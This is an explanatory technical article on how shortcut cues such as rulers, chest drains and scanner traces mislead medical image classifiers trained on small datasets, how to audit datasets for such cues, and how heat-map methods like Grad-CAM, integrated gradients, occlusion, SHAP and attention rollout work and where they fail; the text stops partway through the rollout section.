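# Using attention and saliency maps to find and correct shortcut learning in medical image classifiers trained on small datasets

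## Shortcuts, small datasets and heat maps

Shortcut learning occurs when a model scores well by following a rule that happens to fit its data but fails when the data change. In medical imaging, the rule often relies on something other than the disease, such as a ruler beside a mole, a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, or a tube that doctors inserted after the diagnosis. People who check medical classifiers usually look for such rules with heat maps, which score each region of an image by its importance to the model's output. Checking is harder with a dataset of a few hundred images, because it contains very few examples on which the rule fails.

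### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a program that takes in an image, as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel, and puts out a score for each of several classes, such as melanoma and benign mole. Most medical ones are neural networks: long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Nobody writes the diagnostic rule by hand. Developers collect images whose diagnosis they know (the label), run the network on them, measure with a formula, the loss, how far each score is from the label, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average. Training repeats this many thousands of times. For n images, the quantity it pushes down is

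average loss = (1/n) × [loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image n]

This is called empirical risk minimisation. Every image counts equally in the sum, and the sum does not depend on how the network arrived at its score. A correct answer based on the ruler beside a lesion lowers the total as much as one based on the lesion itself.

A network can fit its training images and still fail on new ones, so developers hold some images back. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training, and keep the test set for a final score. Developers usually create all three by randomly dividing one collection of images. An external test set comes from a hospital, scanner or population that contributed no training images.

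### Two hundred skin images

In a hypothetical collection of 200 skin images, half of them melanomas, rulers appear far more often in the melanoma images because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them.

| | Ruler in the image | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 90 | 10 |
| Benign mole | 10 | 90 |

The rule "ruler means melanoma" correctly classifies 90 melanomas and 90 moles, or 180 of the 200 images. In a clinic where rulers are equally common in both classes, the same rule is right half the time.

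The numbers in this example are invented, but similar cases have been reported. Roberto Novoa, one of the Stanford researchers behind a skin cancer classifier published in 2017, said in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor* that their algorithm was more likely to call a lesion cancer if the image had a ruler in it, because images with rulers in their dataset were more often malignant. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes another skin model with an internal unit for measurement scale bars, which mattered slightly more to its melanoma score than to its score for other lesions. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (Wegley, Hoog and colleagues, 2026) reports ruler marks in 3,445 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019, a widely used public collection, along with dark corners in 9,187 and surgical ink in 621. These counts show only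 that models have the opportunity to learn such shortcuts. The risk depends on how unevenly rulers are distributed across diagnoses.

### Terms

A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an accidental link between an image feature and the label, so it works on the training data but fails where the link is absent. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on new images from the same source. A shortcut works on both and fails only on data that differ systematically from them, whereas the rule the developers wanted works on those data too.

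The cue is the image feature that the shortcut uses, in this case the ruler. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, call it a "shortcut feature" and point out that its link with the label may even reverse in a new setting, which would make the classifier worse than guessing. Discordant images are training images that lack the usual pairing of cue and label. The invented collection has 20 of them, ten melanomas without a ruler and ten moles with one.

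Shortcut cues can be localised, such as a ruler, text tag or chest drain, or diffuse, such as a particular scanner's noise texture, which spreads across the whole image. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) imitated both kinds, using small squares for tags and devices and faint random noise for scanners. Noise that predicted the label made the network overconfident from its earliest layers, which process fine texture, while the squares did so mostly in later layers.

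Shortcut learning also appears in the literature under other names. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) adds artifacts, bias and hidden stratification. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to the questioner's small, involuntary movements, and that it failed when it could not see a questioner who knew the answer.

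### Why average error rewards the ruler

Suppose that the lesion itself, read as well as the network can manage, gives the right diagnosis on 80% of images in each class, whether or not there is a ruler. The presence or absence of a ruler gives it on 90%. In this collection, a ruler makes melanoma nine times as likely as a mole, and a lesion that looks benign makes a mole four times as likely as melanoma. When an image has both, the odds still favour melanoma by nine to four. The network therefore makes the fewest errors by following the ruler every time, and the lesion affects only how confident the score is. If the lesion gave the right diagnosis on 95% of images, its odds would be nineteen to one, and the network would do better to follow the lesion. Shortcuts are therefore most useful to a network where the disease is hard to see, as it is in much of medical imaging.

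Networks are also more likely to rely on features that are easy to learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual training methods favour simple functions, and that the most common loss encourages a network to stop once it has found a simple predictor. A ruler is straight, high in contrast and much the same from one image to the next, whereas melanomas vary.

A network relies more on a shortcut when the link between the shortcut and the label is stronger in training. Boland and colleagues trained a network on 1,120 skin images with a square added at a fixed spot, then tested it on images where the square was equally common in both classes. They compared the true-positive rate (the share of malignant lesions that the network caught) between images where the square agreed with the label and images where it did not. The gap was 0.86 when the link in training was 95%, 0.38 at 85% and 0.27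 at 75%. A network trained without squares had a gap of 0.06.

A network that follows a cue may still have learned to recognize the disease. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a classifier for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on 2,307 chest X-rays. Three quarters of the patients with the condition had a chest drain, the tube that treats it, and three quarters of the others had none. They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. On test images where drain and disease always went together, the AUC was 0.995. Where they never did, it was 0.23, because the classifier ranked healthy patients with drains above sick patients without them. Kina and Petersen then adjusted the scores separately for images with and without drains, without changing the network,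 and the AUC was 0.73 on both sets. The network therefore had information about the lung, but its original scores depended more on the drain. The adjustment requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The classifier relied on the drain more than the experiment with squares would suggest for a 75% link. One likely reason is that Kina and Petersen kept only X-rays on which an automatic drain detector was confident, so the drains were probably easy to detect.

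### Twenty images to memorise

The ruler rule still gets 20 training images wrong, but the network can memorise those images instead of learning to use the lesion. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) built artificial data with a true feature that always matched the label and a false one that matched it 90% of the time but was five times larger, and so quicker to learn. With only these two features available, the model learned the false one first, then switched to the true one because of the errors on the exceptions. When they added random features unique to each example, the model used those to fit the exceptions instead. The training error fell to zero, which left no error to push the model towards the true feature. Medical images also contain many unique details, such as a stray hair, a reflection or the exact pattern of pixel noise, and a network with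 millions of weights can easily memorise 20 images.

Many settings of the weights fit every training image. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain the outcome by arguing that training tends towards the settings that require the least memorising. In the ruler collection, a model that follows the ruler has to memorise 20 images, while one that reads the lesion with 80% accuracy has to memorise 40. Their proof covers only a simplified linear model, but their simulations showed the same pattern. With 3,000 data points and a 90% link between the shortcut and the label, the best small model was wrong on 28.5% of cases in its worst group, and very large models were wrong on about 55%.

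A smaller network does not solve the problem by itself. Sagawa and colleagues found this effect of size when they gave the rare groups extra weight in training. Models of every size did badly on the worst group when trained only to minimize average error.

### Why a held-out split does not reveal it

If a developer sets aside 40 of the 200 images at random as a test set, about 36 will follow the ruler link and four will not, so a classifier that relies only on the ruler will score about 90% there, as it did in training. A classifier that used the lesions themselves and classified 90% of them correctly would get the same score. The validation set contains the same link, so choosing the version with the highest validation accuracy may select for the shortcut.

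Measuring accuracy separately for each group would expose the ruler rule. The groups are the four cells of the table above, one for each combination of label and cue. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them, and for the ruler rule it is zero. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it beside average accuracy because the average weights each group by its size, so rare groups barely affect it. But worst-group accuracy can be computed only if someone has thought of rulers and recorded which images contain them. A test set of 40 images also has only about two melanomas without a ruler. With two, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

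Testing on external data can expose a shortcut, but only if the shortcut is less closely linked to the disease in that data. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained a pneumothorax classifier on 24,000 X-rays from one American collection, CheXpert, and tested it on held-out CheXpert images and on images from another collection, NIH-CXR14. The healthy test patients had no chest drains. On CheXpert the AUC was 0.81 overall, 0.85 when all the sick patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH-CXR14 the three figures were 0.74, 0.81 and 0.66. The overall score was lower on the new data, but the classifier still did better when the sick patients had drains, because doctors at other hospitals also treat a collapsed lung with a drain.

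Many studies never test their models on external data. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that 18.8% of the studies it covered used external data. Scores usually fall when researchers do run this test. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep learning studies in which most models did worse on external data and almost a quarter lost more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. All six models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* also did at least slightly worse. Older patients or a different mix of cases can also lower scores, so a drop is a reason to look for a shortcut but does not prove that the model uses one.

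### What counts as small

In this setting, a small dataset has from tens to a few thousand training images. *Acral melanoma detection using a convolutional neural network for dermoscopy images* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used 724 images of lesions on hands and feet. The 350 melanoma images came from 81 patients and the 374 benign images from 194. Images of the same patient tend to share skin, lighting and camera, so the number of independent examples is closer to 275.

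"Small" refers to the dataset, not the network, which is often the same one that others train on a million photographs. Large datasets also contain shortcuts, and Geirhos and colleagues stress that adding data rarely removes them. But small datasets lack discordant images, in which the shortcut points to the wrong diagnosis, for both training and testing. In a small dataset, an irrelevant feature can also correlate with the diagnosis by chance.

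### Heat maps and two meanings of "attention"

Scores may not reveal a shortcut, so auditors look at what the classifier used. A heat map, here also called a saliency map or attribution map, gives each region of an image a number for its importance to the classifier's output and displays the numbers as colours over the image. If a classifier relies on rulers, the map should show bright colour on the ruler and little on the mole. An auditor can judge this by eye or against a region mask, which outlines the part of the image that should matter for the diagnosis, such as the lungs or the lesion.

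People often use "attention map" loosely to mean a heat map from any kind of network, and say that it shows where the model "looks". "Attention" also has a technical meaning in transformers, which are networks that cut the image into square patches and repeatedly update the description of each patch by mixing in information from the others. The attention weights are the proportions of the mix. They are easy to extract and display, but they do not by themselves measure how much a patch affects the output. A patch can have a large weight at one step and hardly affect the diagnosis, because later steps may discard what it contributed.

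A bright patch on a true heat map also needs careful interpretation. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++, a common heat-map method, consistently highlights a ruler in the corner of images from a public skin collection, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. The highlighting may therefore reflect how the map was made as well as the classifier's reliance on the ruler. Heat maps can also fail to reveal shortcuts that are spread across the image. Scanner noise covers the lesion along with everything else, so a classifier that relies on the noise can produce a heat map centred on the lesion.

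## Listing the cues a dataset could teach

An audit can begin before anyone trains a disease classifier. A cue can become a shortcut only if it is linked to the label in the training images and a network can detect it in those images. Auditors can check both conditions using only the images and their accompanying records.

### Tabulating the label against everything else

The auditor makes a spreadsheet with one row per image, a column for the label, and columns for whatever else is known about the image, such as the hospital, scanner, date, view, the patient's sex and age, and any devices or markings in the picture. Image files often record the scanner, date and view, but someone usually has to look at the pictures to find devices and markings, which is feasible for a few hundred images. For public collections, Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) maintain an online review of known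 problems, including shortcuts, which can suggest more columns.

The auditor then counts how often each attribute occurs in each class. These are the counts for an invented collection of 200 chest X-rays, 100 of them showing pneumonia:

| Attribute | With pneumonia | Without | Gap (points) | Discordant images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (the rest are from B) | 80 | 30 | 50 | 20 sick, 30 healthy |
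| Portable scanner | 70 | 15 | 55 | 30 sick, 15 healthy |
| Front-to-back view | 75 | 20 | 55 | 25 sick, 20 healthy |
| Female | 48 | 52 | 4 | 48 sick, 48 healthy |
| Aged 65 or over | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 sick, 40 healthy |
| Tube or wire visible | 45 | 5 | 40 | 55 sick, 5 healthy |
| Text marker | 65 | 0 | 65 | 35 sick, 0 healthy |

The last column matters as much as the gap. Sixty images break the link between tubes and pneumonia, but only five of them show healthy patients with a tube, and only on those five would the rule "a tube means pneumonia" raise a false alarm. No healthy patient has a text marker, so the rule "a marker means pneumonia" is never wrong in this collection, however it is split.

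Several cues on the list may also occur together. For example, very sick patients cannot walk to the X-ray department, so staff bring a portable scanner to the bed, take the picture from the front and stamp the image. Cross-tabulating the cues shows which ones appear separately in the dataset.

Some links between a recorded feature and the diagnosis are legitimate. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises comparing the distributions of recorded features between subsets. In its example, the diagnosis may depend on a patient's age, but the choice of slide scanner should not. Pneumonia is more common in old people, so a link with age may hold at other hospitals. Someone who knows the disease has to decide which links are accidental.

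### Links that arise by chance

Small collections acquire links even when nothing about the hospital or the patients produces them. Suppose that half of all patients have some attribute, that it has nothing to do with the disease, and that a developer collects 20 images per class. On average, ten images in each class will have it. But the two counts will differ by six or more, for example 13 against 7, about 8% of the time. That is a gap of at least 30 percentage points. (The exact figure comes from the binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin tosses. The chance is the same as that of getting at least 26 or at most 14 heads in 40 tosses.)

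An auditor who fills in 20 columns gives chance 20 opportunities. If the attributes are independent of one another, the probability of at least one gap of this size is

1 − (1 − 0.081)²⁰ ≈ 0.81

or about 80%. Real attributes overlap, as the scanner and the view do, which lowers the figure. Several images of the same patient raise it, because they are not separate tosses.

With 2,000 images per class, chance would almost never produce a 30-point gap. It would produce a gap of just under 3 points or more 8% of the time.

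A different problem is that a small class may contain no examples of a rare attribute. If 10% of patients have a pacemaker, a class of 20 images will include none about 12% of the time, which leaves an empty cell like the one for text markers. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of public CT collections, did not rate collections with fewer than 100 cases for bias because they would have been high-risk in nearly every category.

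An auditor can use a significance test to check whether a gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but even a chance gap should stay on the list, because a network can exploit it as easily as any other. A gap that arose by chance will tend to vanish in new images from the same hospital, while one that comes from the hospital's habits will persist there and may vanish only in images from elsewhere.

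### Pooling sources

Adding images from elsewhere to a small dataset can create links between cues and diagnoses that neither source had. In another invented example, a specialist skin clinic and a general one each contribute 100 images. The specialist clinic sees mostly melanomas and includes a ruler in 80% of its pictures. The general clinic sees mostly harmless moles and includes a ruler in 20%. Neither clinic's use of rulers depends on the lesion, but in the combined dataset rulers appear more often with melanomas than with moles.

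| | Melanoma, ruler | Melanoma, no ruler | Mole, ruler | Mole, no ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist clinic | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| General clinic | 4 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Pooled | 68 | 32 | 32 | 68 |

Within each clinic, the presence of a ruler is unrelated to the diagnosis, but in the pooled data rulers appear in 68% of melanomas and 32% of moles. If the clinics also use different cameras, a classifier could label 160 of the 200 images correctly from the camera alone. Checking class sizes would not reveal the problem, because the pooled data contain 100 melanomas and 100 moles.

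ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a real collection of skin images with this structure. The images came from a clinic for high-risk patients and a general practice, which used different cameras, and one of them regularly used rulers. In the extreme case, a collection takes all its sick patients from one source and all its healthy ones from another. Such a collection has no discordant images for the source, or for anything else that differs completely between the two.

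Pooling also makes it harder to know where an image came from. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, examined 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. They explain that merging can skew the data because the sources may differ in which patients they recruited, how they defined the labels, or what share of the patients were sick. They also found at least 118,000 pairs of duplicates, often because one dataset had absorbed another and released it under a new name. A developer who adds images from two public datasets to a small one may therefore train and test on the same scan, or wrongly treat a test set as external. The spreadsheet needs a column for the original source of each image as well as one for the collection it was downloaded from.

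### Whether a network can detect the attribute

A classifier can exploit a link between hospital and diagnosis only if the images contain some trace of the hospital. To check for one, the auditor trains a network to predict the hospital instead of the disease, usually with cross-validation. The auditor splits the images into, say, three parts and predicts the hospital for each part with a network trained on the other two, so that every prediction comes from a network that was not trained on that image.

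The result can mislead because the attribute is correlated with the disease. In the X-ray collection above, a network that recognised pneumonia perfectly could predict "hospital A" for every sick patient and "hospital B" for every healthy one. It would be right on 150 of 200 images without detecting anything about the hospital.

In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem with an "invisible artifact". They left a set of skin images unchanged and added a made-up yes/no attribute, correlated with malignancy, to the spreadsheet only. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted the attribute well above chance, although it was not visible in the images. This apparent success disappeared when the researchers measured performance separately on malignant and benign images. An auditor should likewise look for the hospital's trace within each class.

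Separating the classes can create a false trace when the label is a consequence of what the data show, as in predicting death in intensive care. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of patients who died. Those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, since something must have caused their death, so injury and disease appear linked among the dead even if they are unrelated among patients in general. In most diagnostic imaging, the disease causes the appearance, so separating the classes is correct.

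Networks can detect very faint attributes. Pavlak and colleagues added random noise to images and reduced its strength below what people can see. At a strength of 0.05, a network still identified the noisy images perfectly. Its AUC fell to 0.71 at 0.01, and it performed at chance at 0.001. Looking at the images is therefore not enough to rule out diffuse cues.

The researchers also checked whether detectability predicts harm, using 36 combinations of artificial artifact and strength of its link to the diagnosis. They trained malignancy classifiers on each combination, then compared the classifiers' scores on images with the usual link and on images where the artifact always accompanied the wrong diagnosis. The test detected the artifact in 32 combinations. The other four all involved very light image compression, and the classifiers' scores barely differed between the two sets of images.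 Stronger links produced larger drops in score, as did more detectable artifacts when links were equally strong.

### G-AUDIT

In July 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing), a tool that combines the two checks. G-AUDIT extends the method in *Data AUDIT* to text and tables. Drenkow and colleagues released a first version of the study in 2025, and ICT&health reports that the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*.

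The tool scores each attribute on two measures. Utility is how much knowing the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. With two equally common classes, the label starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. In the earlier collection of skin images, where rulers matched the diagnosis 90% of the time, knowing whether a ruler is present reduces that uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the ruler's utility is 0.53. The utility falls to 0.19 for a 75% match and 0.03 for a 60% match. Detectability applies the same formula to the attribute and a network's prediction of it from the image. G-AUDIT adjusts both scores for the number of categories and chance agreement.

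On ISIC 2019, with the diagnoses reduced to malignant or benign, the scores were:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The picture's year and original size are the riskiest cues, probably because they identify the camera or the clinic. The network could predict the original size even though every image had been shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. Skin colour was fairly detectable but had no link to the label in this collection, so it would not help a classifier predict malignancy.

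A utility as low as 0.05 can matter. In a balanced collection, a yes/no cue has about this utility when it matches the label 63% of the time. Drenkow and colleagues estimated the possible damage by adding an obvious artificial mark to the images, linking it to the label with varying strength, and testing the trained classifiers on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. When the mark's utility matched that of year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since real cues are harder to detect than the mark and rarely reverse completely.

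In the other two datasets, too, the way the data were collected often mattered more than who the patients were. In doctors' notes that might contain stigmatising language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of three tasks. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

The two studies used datasets of 7,387 and 25,331 images. With 40 images, the network that predicts the attribute may fail because it has too few examples, especially if the auditor splits them by class. A low detectability score on a small dataset is therefore only weak evidence that the images don't reveal the attribute, though a high score is still a warning.

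### Recognising the device

Images from a few hundred patients can be enough for a network to learn which device took them, if the device leaves a strong trace. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which fires laser pulses into tissue and records the returning sound waves. The dataset contained calf images from 295 people, about half of them with narrowed leg arteries, taken with two devices of the same model. Broken sensors and electrical noise left different marks on each device's images. After the researchers corrected these as well as they could, a network still identified the device perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. Given patches of 3 by 3 millimetres at several wavelengths, it scored 0.98, so the trace was spread across the image.

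They then trained disease classifiers on selections of the data in which device and disease were linked to different degrees. They measured the link with the phi coefficient, which is 0 for no link and 1 (or −1) for a perfect one. At 0.25, the classifier was already biased, and more inclined to call patients sick on one device than on the other. At 1, its answers depended on the device alone. The heat maps were brightest in the central tissue when there was no link, and shifted with stronger links towards deep, noisy regions and the area above the skin, where there is no tissue to diagnose.

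In a balanced collection, a phi of 0.25 means that device and diagnosis match 62.5% of the time. The 30-point gap in the calculation above, 13 of 20 against 7 of 20, has a phi of 0.30. An accidental link in a dataset of 40 images can therefore be stronger than one that biased these classifiers. The comparison has limits because the conditions were unusually favourable for learning a shortcut. The device was trivial to recognise, while the disease was hard to recognise, with an AUC of about 0.77. The two devices were also different versions of the model, so other pairs may be harder to tell apart.

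Using a single device does not remove the risk. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out and software changes, so if a study scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers later, the state of the machine becomes a cue. Checking the date column in the spreadsheet can reveal this.

### Testing embeddings

Many developers of small classifiers start from a network that someone else has trained and use its embeddings, the lists of numbers that summarise each image. An auditor can test these for attributes directly, which takes much less computation than training a new network for each one. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 20 such tests in a software package and benchmarks 13. The simplest is a linear probe, which checks whether a weighted sum of the numbers can predict the attribute. Others look for clusters or compare error rates between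 groups. The package counts how many tests flag a problem.

On 2,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, with embeddings from seven networks, six to eight of the 13 tests flagged the patient's sex, and six or seven flagged race. These counts overstate the evidence, because three of the tests also flagged a shortcut every time on artificial data that had none. Without those three, the counts fall to three to five out of ten for sex and three or four for race. A fourth test, which flagged sex and race for every network on CheXpert, also flagged a shortcut every time on the artificial data once the embeddings had 512 numbers, and real embeddings can be longer.

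Requiring at least seven alarms out of 12 eliminated false positives on the artificial data but missed the weakest shortcuts. Linear probes detected sex in most of the CheXpert embeddings but never race, which several other tests flagged. An auditor who relies only on a probe can therefore miss an attribute, but treating every alarm as a detection will produce many false positives. Running the same tests on a randomly shuffled copy of the attribute column gives a baseline for the dataset.

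### Missing columns and unused cues

All these methods work only on attributes that someone has recorded. G-AUDIT's ranking of ISIC 2019 omits rulers, although thousands of the collection's images have ruler marks, because the records it used had no column for them. In the earlier study, Pavlak and colleagues had such a column for HAM10000, a related skin collection, and ranked rulers third among possible shortcuts, behind data source and skin type and ahead of surgical ink. Both studies also scored attributes one at a time, so they could miss a pair that is informative only in combination.

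An attribute can also pass both tests without affecting the classifier's diagnosis. When Bender and colleagues balanced device and disease in the training data, the network's early layers still carried information about the device, but the classifier treated patients on both devices about equally. The list therefore contains possible shortcuts, and finding out which ones the classifier uses requires examining it after training.

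## Computing a heat map and checking that it reflects the model

Auditors usually compute heat maps to find out which of the listed cues a trained classifier relies on. Each method below takes a trained network, one image and a chosen class, and returns a grid of numbers. The methods define importance differently, so their maps can differ for the same classifier and image. In the formulas, f(x) is the network's score for the chosen class on image x, before conversion to a probability, and xᵢ is the value of pixel i.

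### Input gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The simplest heat map shows the size of this rate:

importance of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Training software already calculates gradients to adjust the weights. It can also calculate them for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network, from the score to the image. The map therefore takes little computation and has one value per pixel, but it is usually speckled. A variant called SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

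A gradient measures how the score responds to a very small change in the input, so a gradient map can miss an important feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the score is 1. Similarly, if a classifier is already certain because of a ruler in the image, making the ruler slightly fainter could leave the score unchanged, and the map would then not highlight the ruler.

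### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline image b, usually completely black, to the real image:

importance of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight path from b to x

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the score. The pixel values should add up to f(x) − f(b), so the auditor can check the calculation by summing them. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the path usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, so a map requires 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The map has one value per pixel, and negative values mark evidence against the class.

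The choice of baseline in integrated gradients can hide a cue. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel scores exactly zero against a black baseline, however much the classifier relies on it. The usual black baseline therefore cannot reveal reliance on the black corners of a skin image. A white baseline would reveal it but would hide reliance on white pixels, such as those in a text tag, so both maps are worth computing.

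Positive and negative values can also occur side by side. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative values inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges. The values over such a lesion could add up to nearly zero even though the lesion matters.

### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks, the most common type in medical imaging, pass small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a pattern appears at each place. In the later layers, the grids are coarser and the patterns more complex. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, combines the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over all the cells of each feature map Aₖ to get a weight αₖ, adds up the weighted maps, and replaces negative values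 with zero:

αₖ = average over all cells of ∂f/∂Aₖ

Grad-CAM map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Here is the calculation for two feature maps with two rows and two columns:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1, weight 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature map 2, weight −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weighted sum | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Grad-CAM map | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

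The pattern at the bottom right lowered the score, but that corner has the same value in the finished map as the two empty corners. Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and because their maps located objects less accurately when negative values were kept.

In a diagnosis with two classes, a shortcut can serve as evidence against disease, and therefore for health. If one hospital's tag appears mostly on healthy patients' X-rays, a Grad-CAM map for "pneumonia" will omit the tag even if the classifier relies on it. The auditor should therefore make a map for each class. If the network has only one output, reversing the sign of the gradients produces the map for "healthy". In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and the new map has 0.6 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere.

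### Small cues on a coarse grid

Grad-CAM needs only one run of the network and part of a backward pass, but its maps are coarse. They were 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and they are 7 by 7 in many newer ones. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7-by-7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels. If the developer shrank the image from an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell spans about 286 pixels of the original's width.

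A tag of 10 by 10 pixels fills about a tenth of one cell in this grid. Software then stretches the grid smoothly over the image, so a single high value becomes a round glow that spreads into neighbouring cells. A small lesion and the ruler beside it can fall under the same glow, so the auditor cannot tell which of them produced it. The glow may also be off-centre from the feature that caused it, because each cell responds to a wider area of the image than the square it covers. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from those layers distinguished much less well between classes.

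### Occlusion

Occlusion measures importance directly. It covers part of the image with a grey square, records how much the score falls, and repeats this across the image:

importance of region r = f(x) − f(x with r covered)

The auditor sets the map's resolution by choosing the size of the square. Moving a 16-pixel square across a 224-pixel image in steps of 16 takes 14 × 14 = 196 runs of the network, and steps of 8 take 27 × 27 = 729. This is a lot of computation for a million images but manageable for a few hundred. The method needs only the network's scores, so it also works on commercial products whose weights are hidden.

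The square can itself distort the result. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may fall because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Occlusion can also miss cues when any one of them is enough to produce the same score. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 if an image contains a hospital tag or a chest drain, and 0 if it contains neither. If an image contains both, covering either one leaves the score at 1, so both appear unimportant.

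### SHAP on image regions

SHAP deals with this problem by trying combinations. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants. The auditor divides the image into regions, hides them all, and reveals them one at a time. Each region gets credit for the change in score when it appears, averaged over every possible order:

importance of region r = average over all orders of [f(earlier regions and r) − f(earlier regions)]

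In the example with the tag and the drain, whichever appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets a value of 0.5.

With ten regions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of hidden and visible regions, few enough to calculate the values exactly. With 20 there are over a million, so software estimates the values from a sample, often of hundreds or thousands of combinations. Each region gets a single value, so if an outline joins the tag to a large piece of background, both share that value. Many combinations also look strange, with a few patches of tissue on a blank background, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that this could make the values misleading.

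Even exact calculations can disagree, because the methods divide credit differently. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the score equals the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole score to the smaller input, while Shapley values give half to each. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

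### Attention rollout

A vision transformer typically divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Many versions add a class token, an extra slot that gathers information from the patches and is used to make the diagnosis. The attention weights in the last layer show which patches the class token draws on, but by then each patch's description contains information from other patches.

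For example, suppose patch A contains a tag and patch B is blank. In the first layer, 80% of B's attention goes to A and 20% to itself. In the second and last layer, the class token attends only to B. The last layer's attention weights are therefore all on the blank patch, even though B now carries information from the tag.

Attention rollout, proposed by Abnar and Zuidema (2020) in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, traces these paths back to the image. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to what was already there, so rollout averages the attention matrix Wₗ of layer l with the identity matrix I, which stands for the unchanged part. It then multiplies the layers together:

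Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

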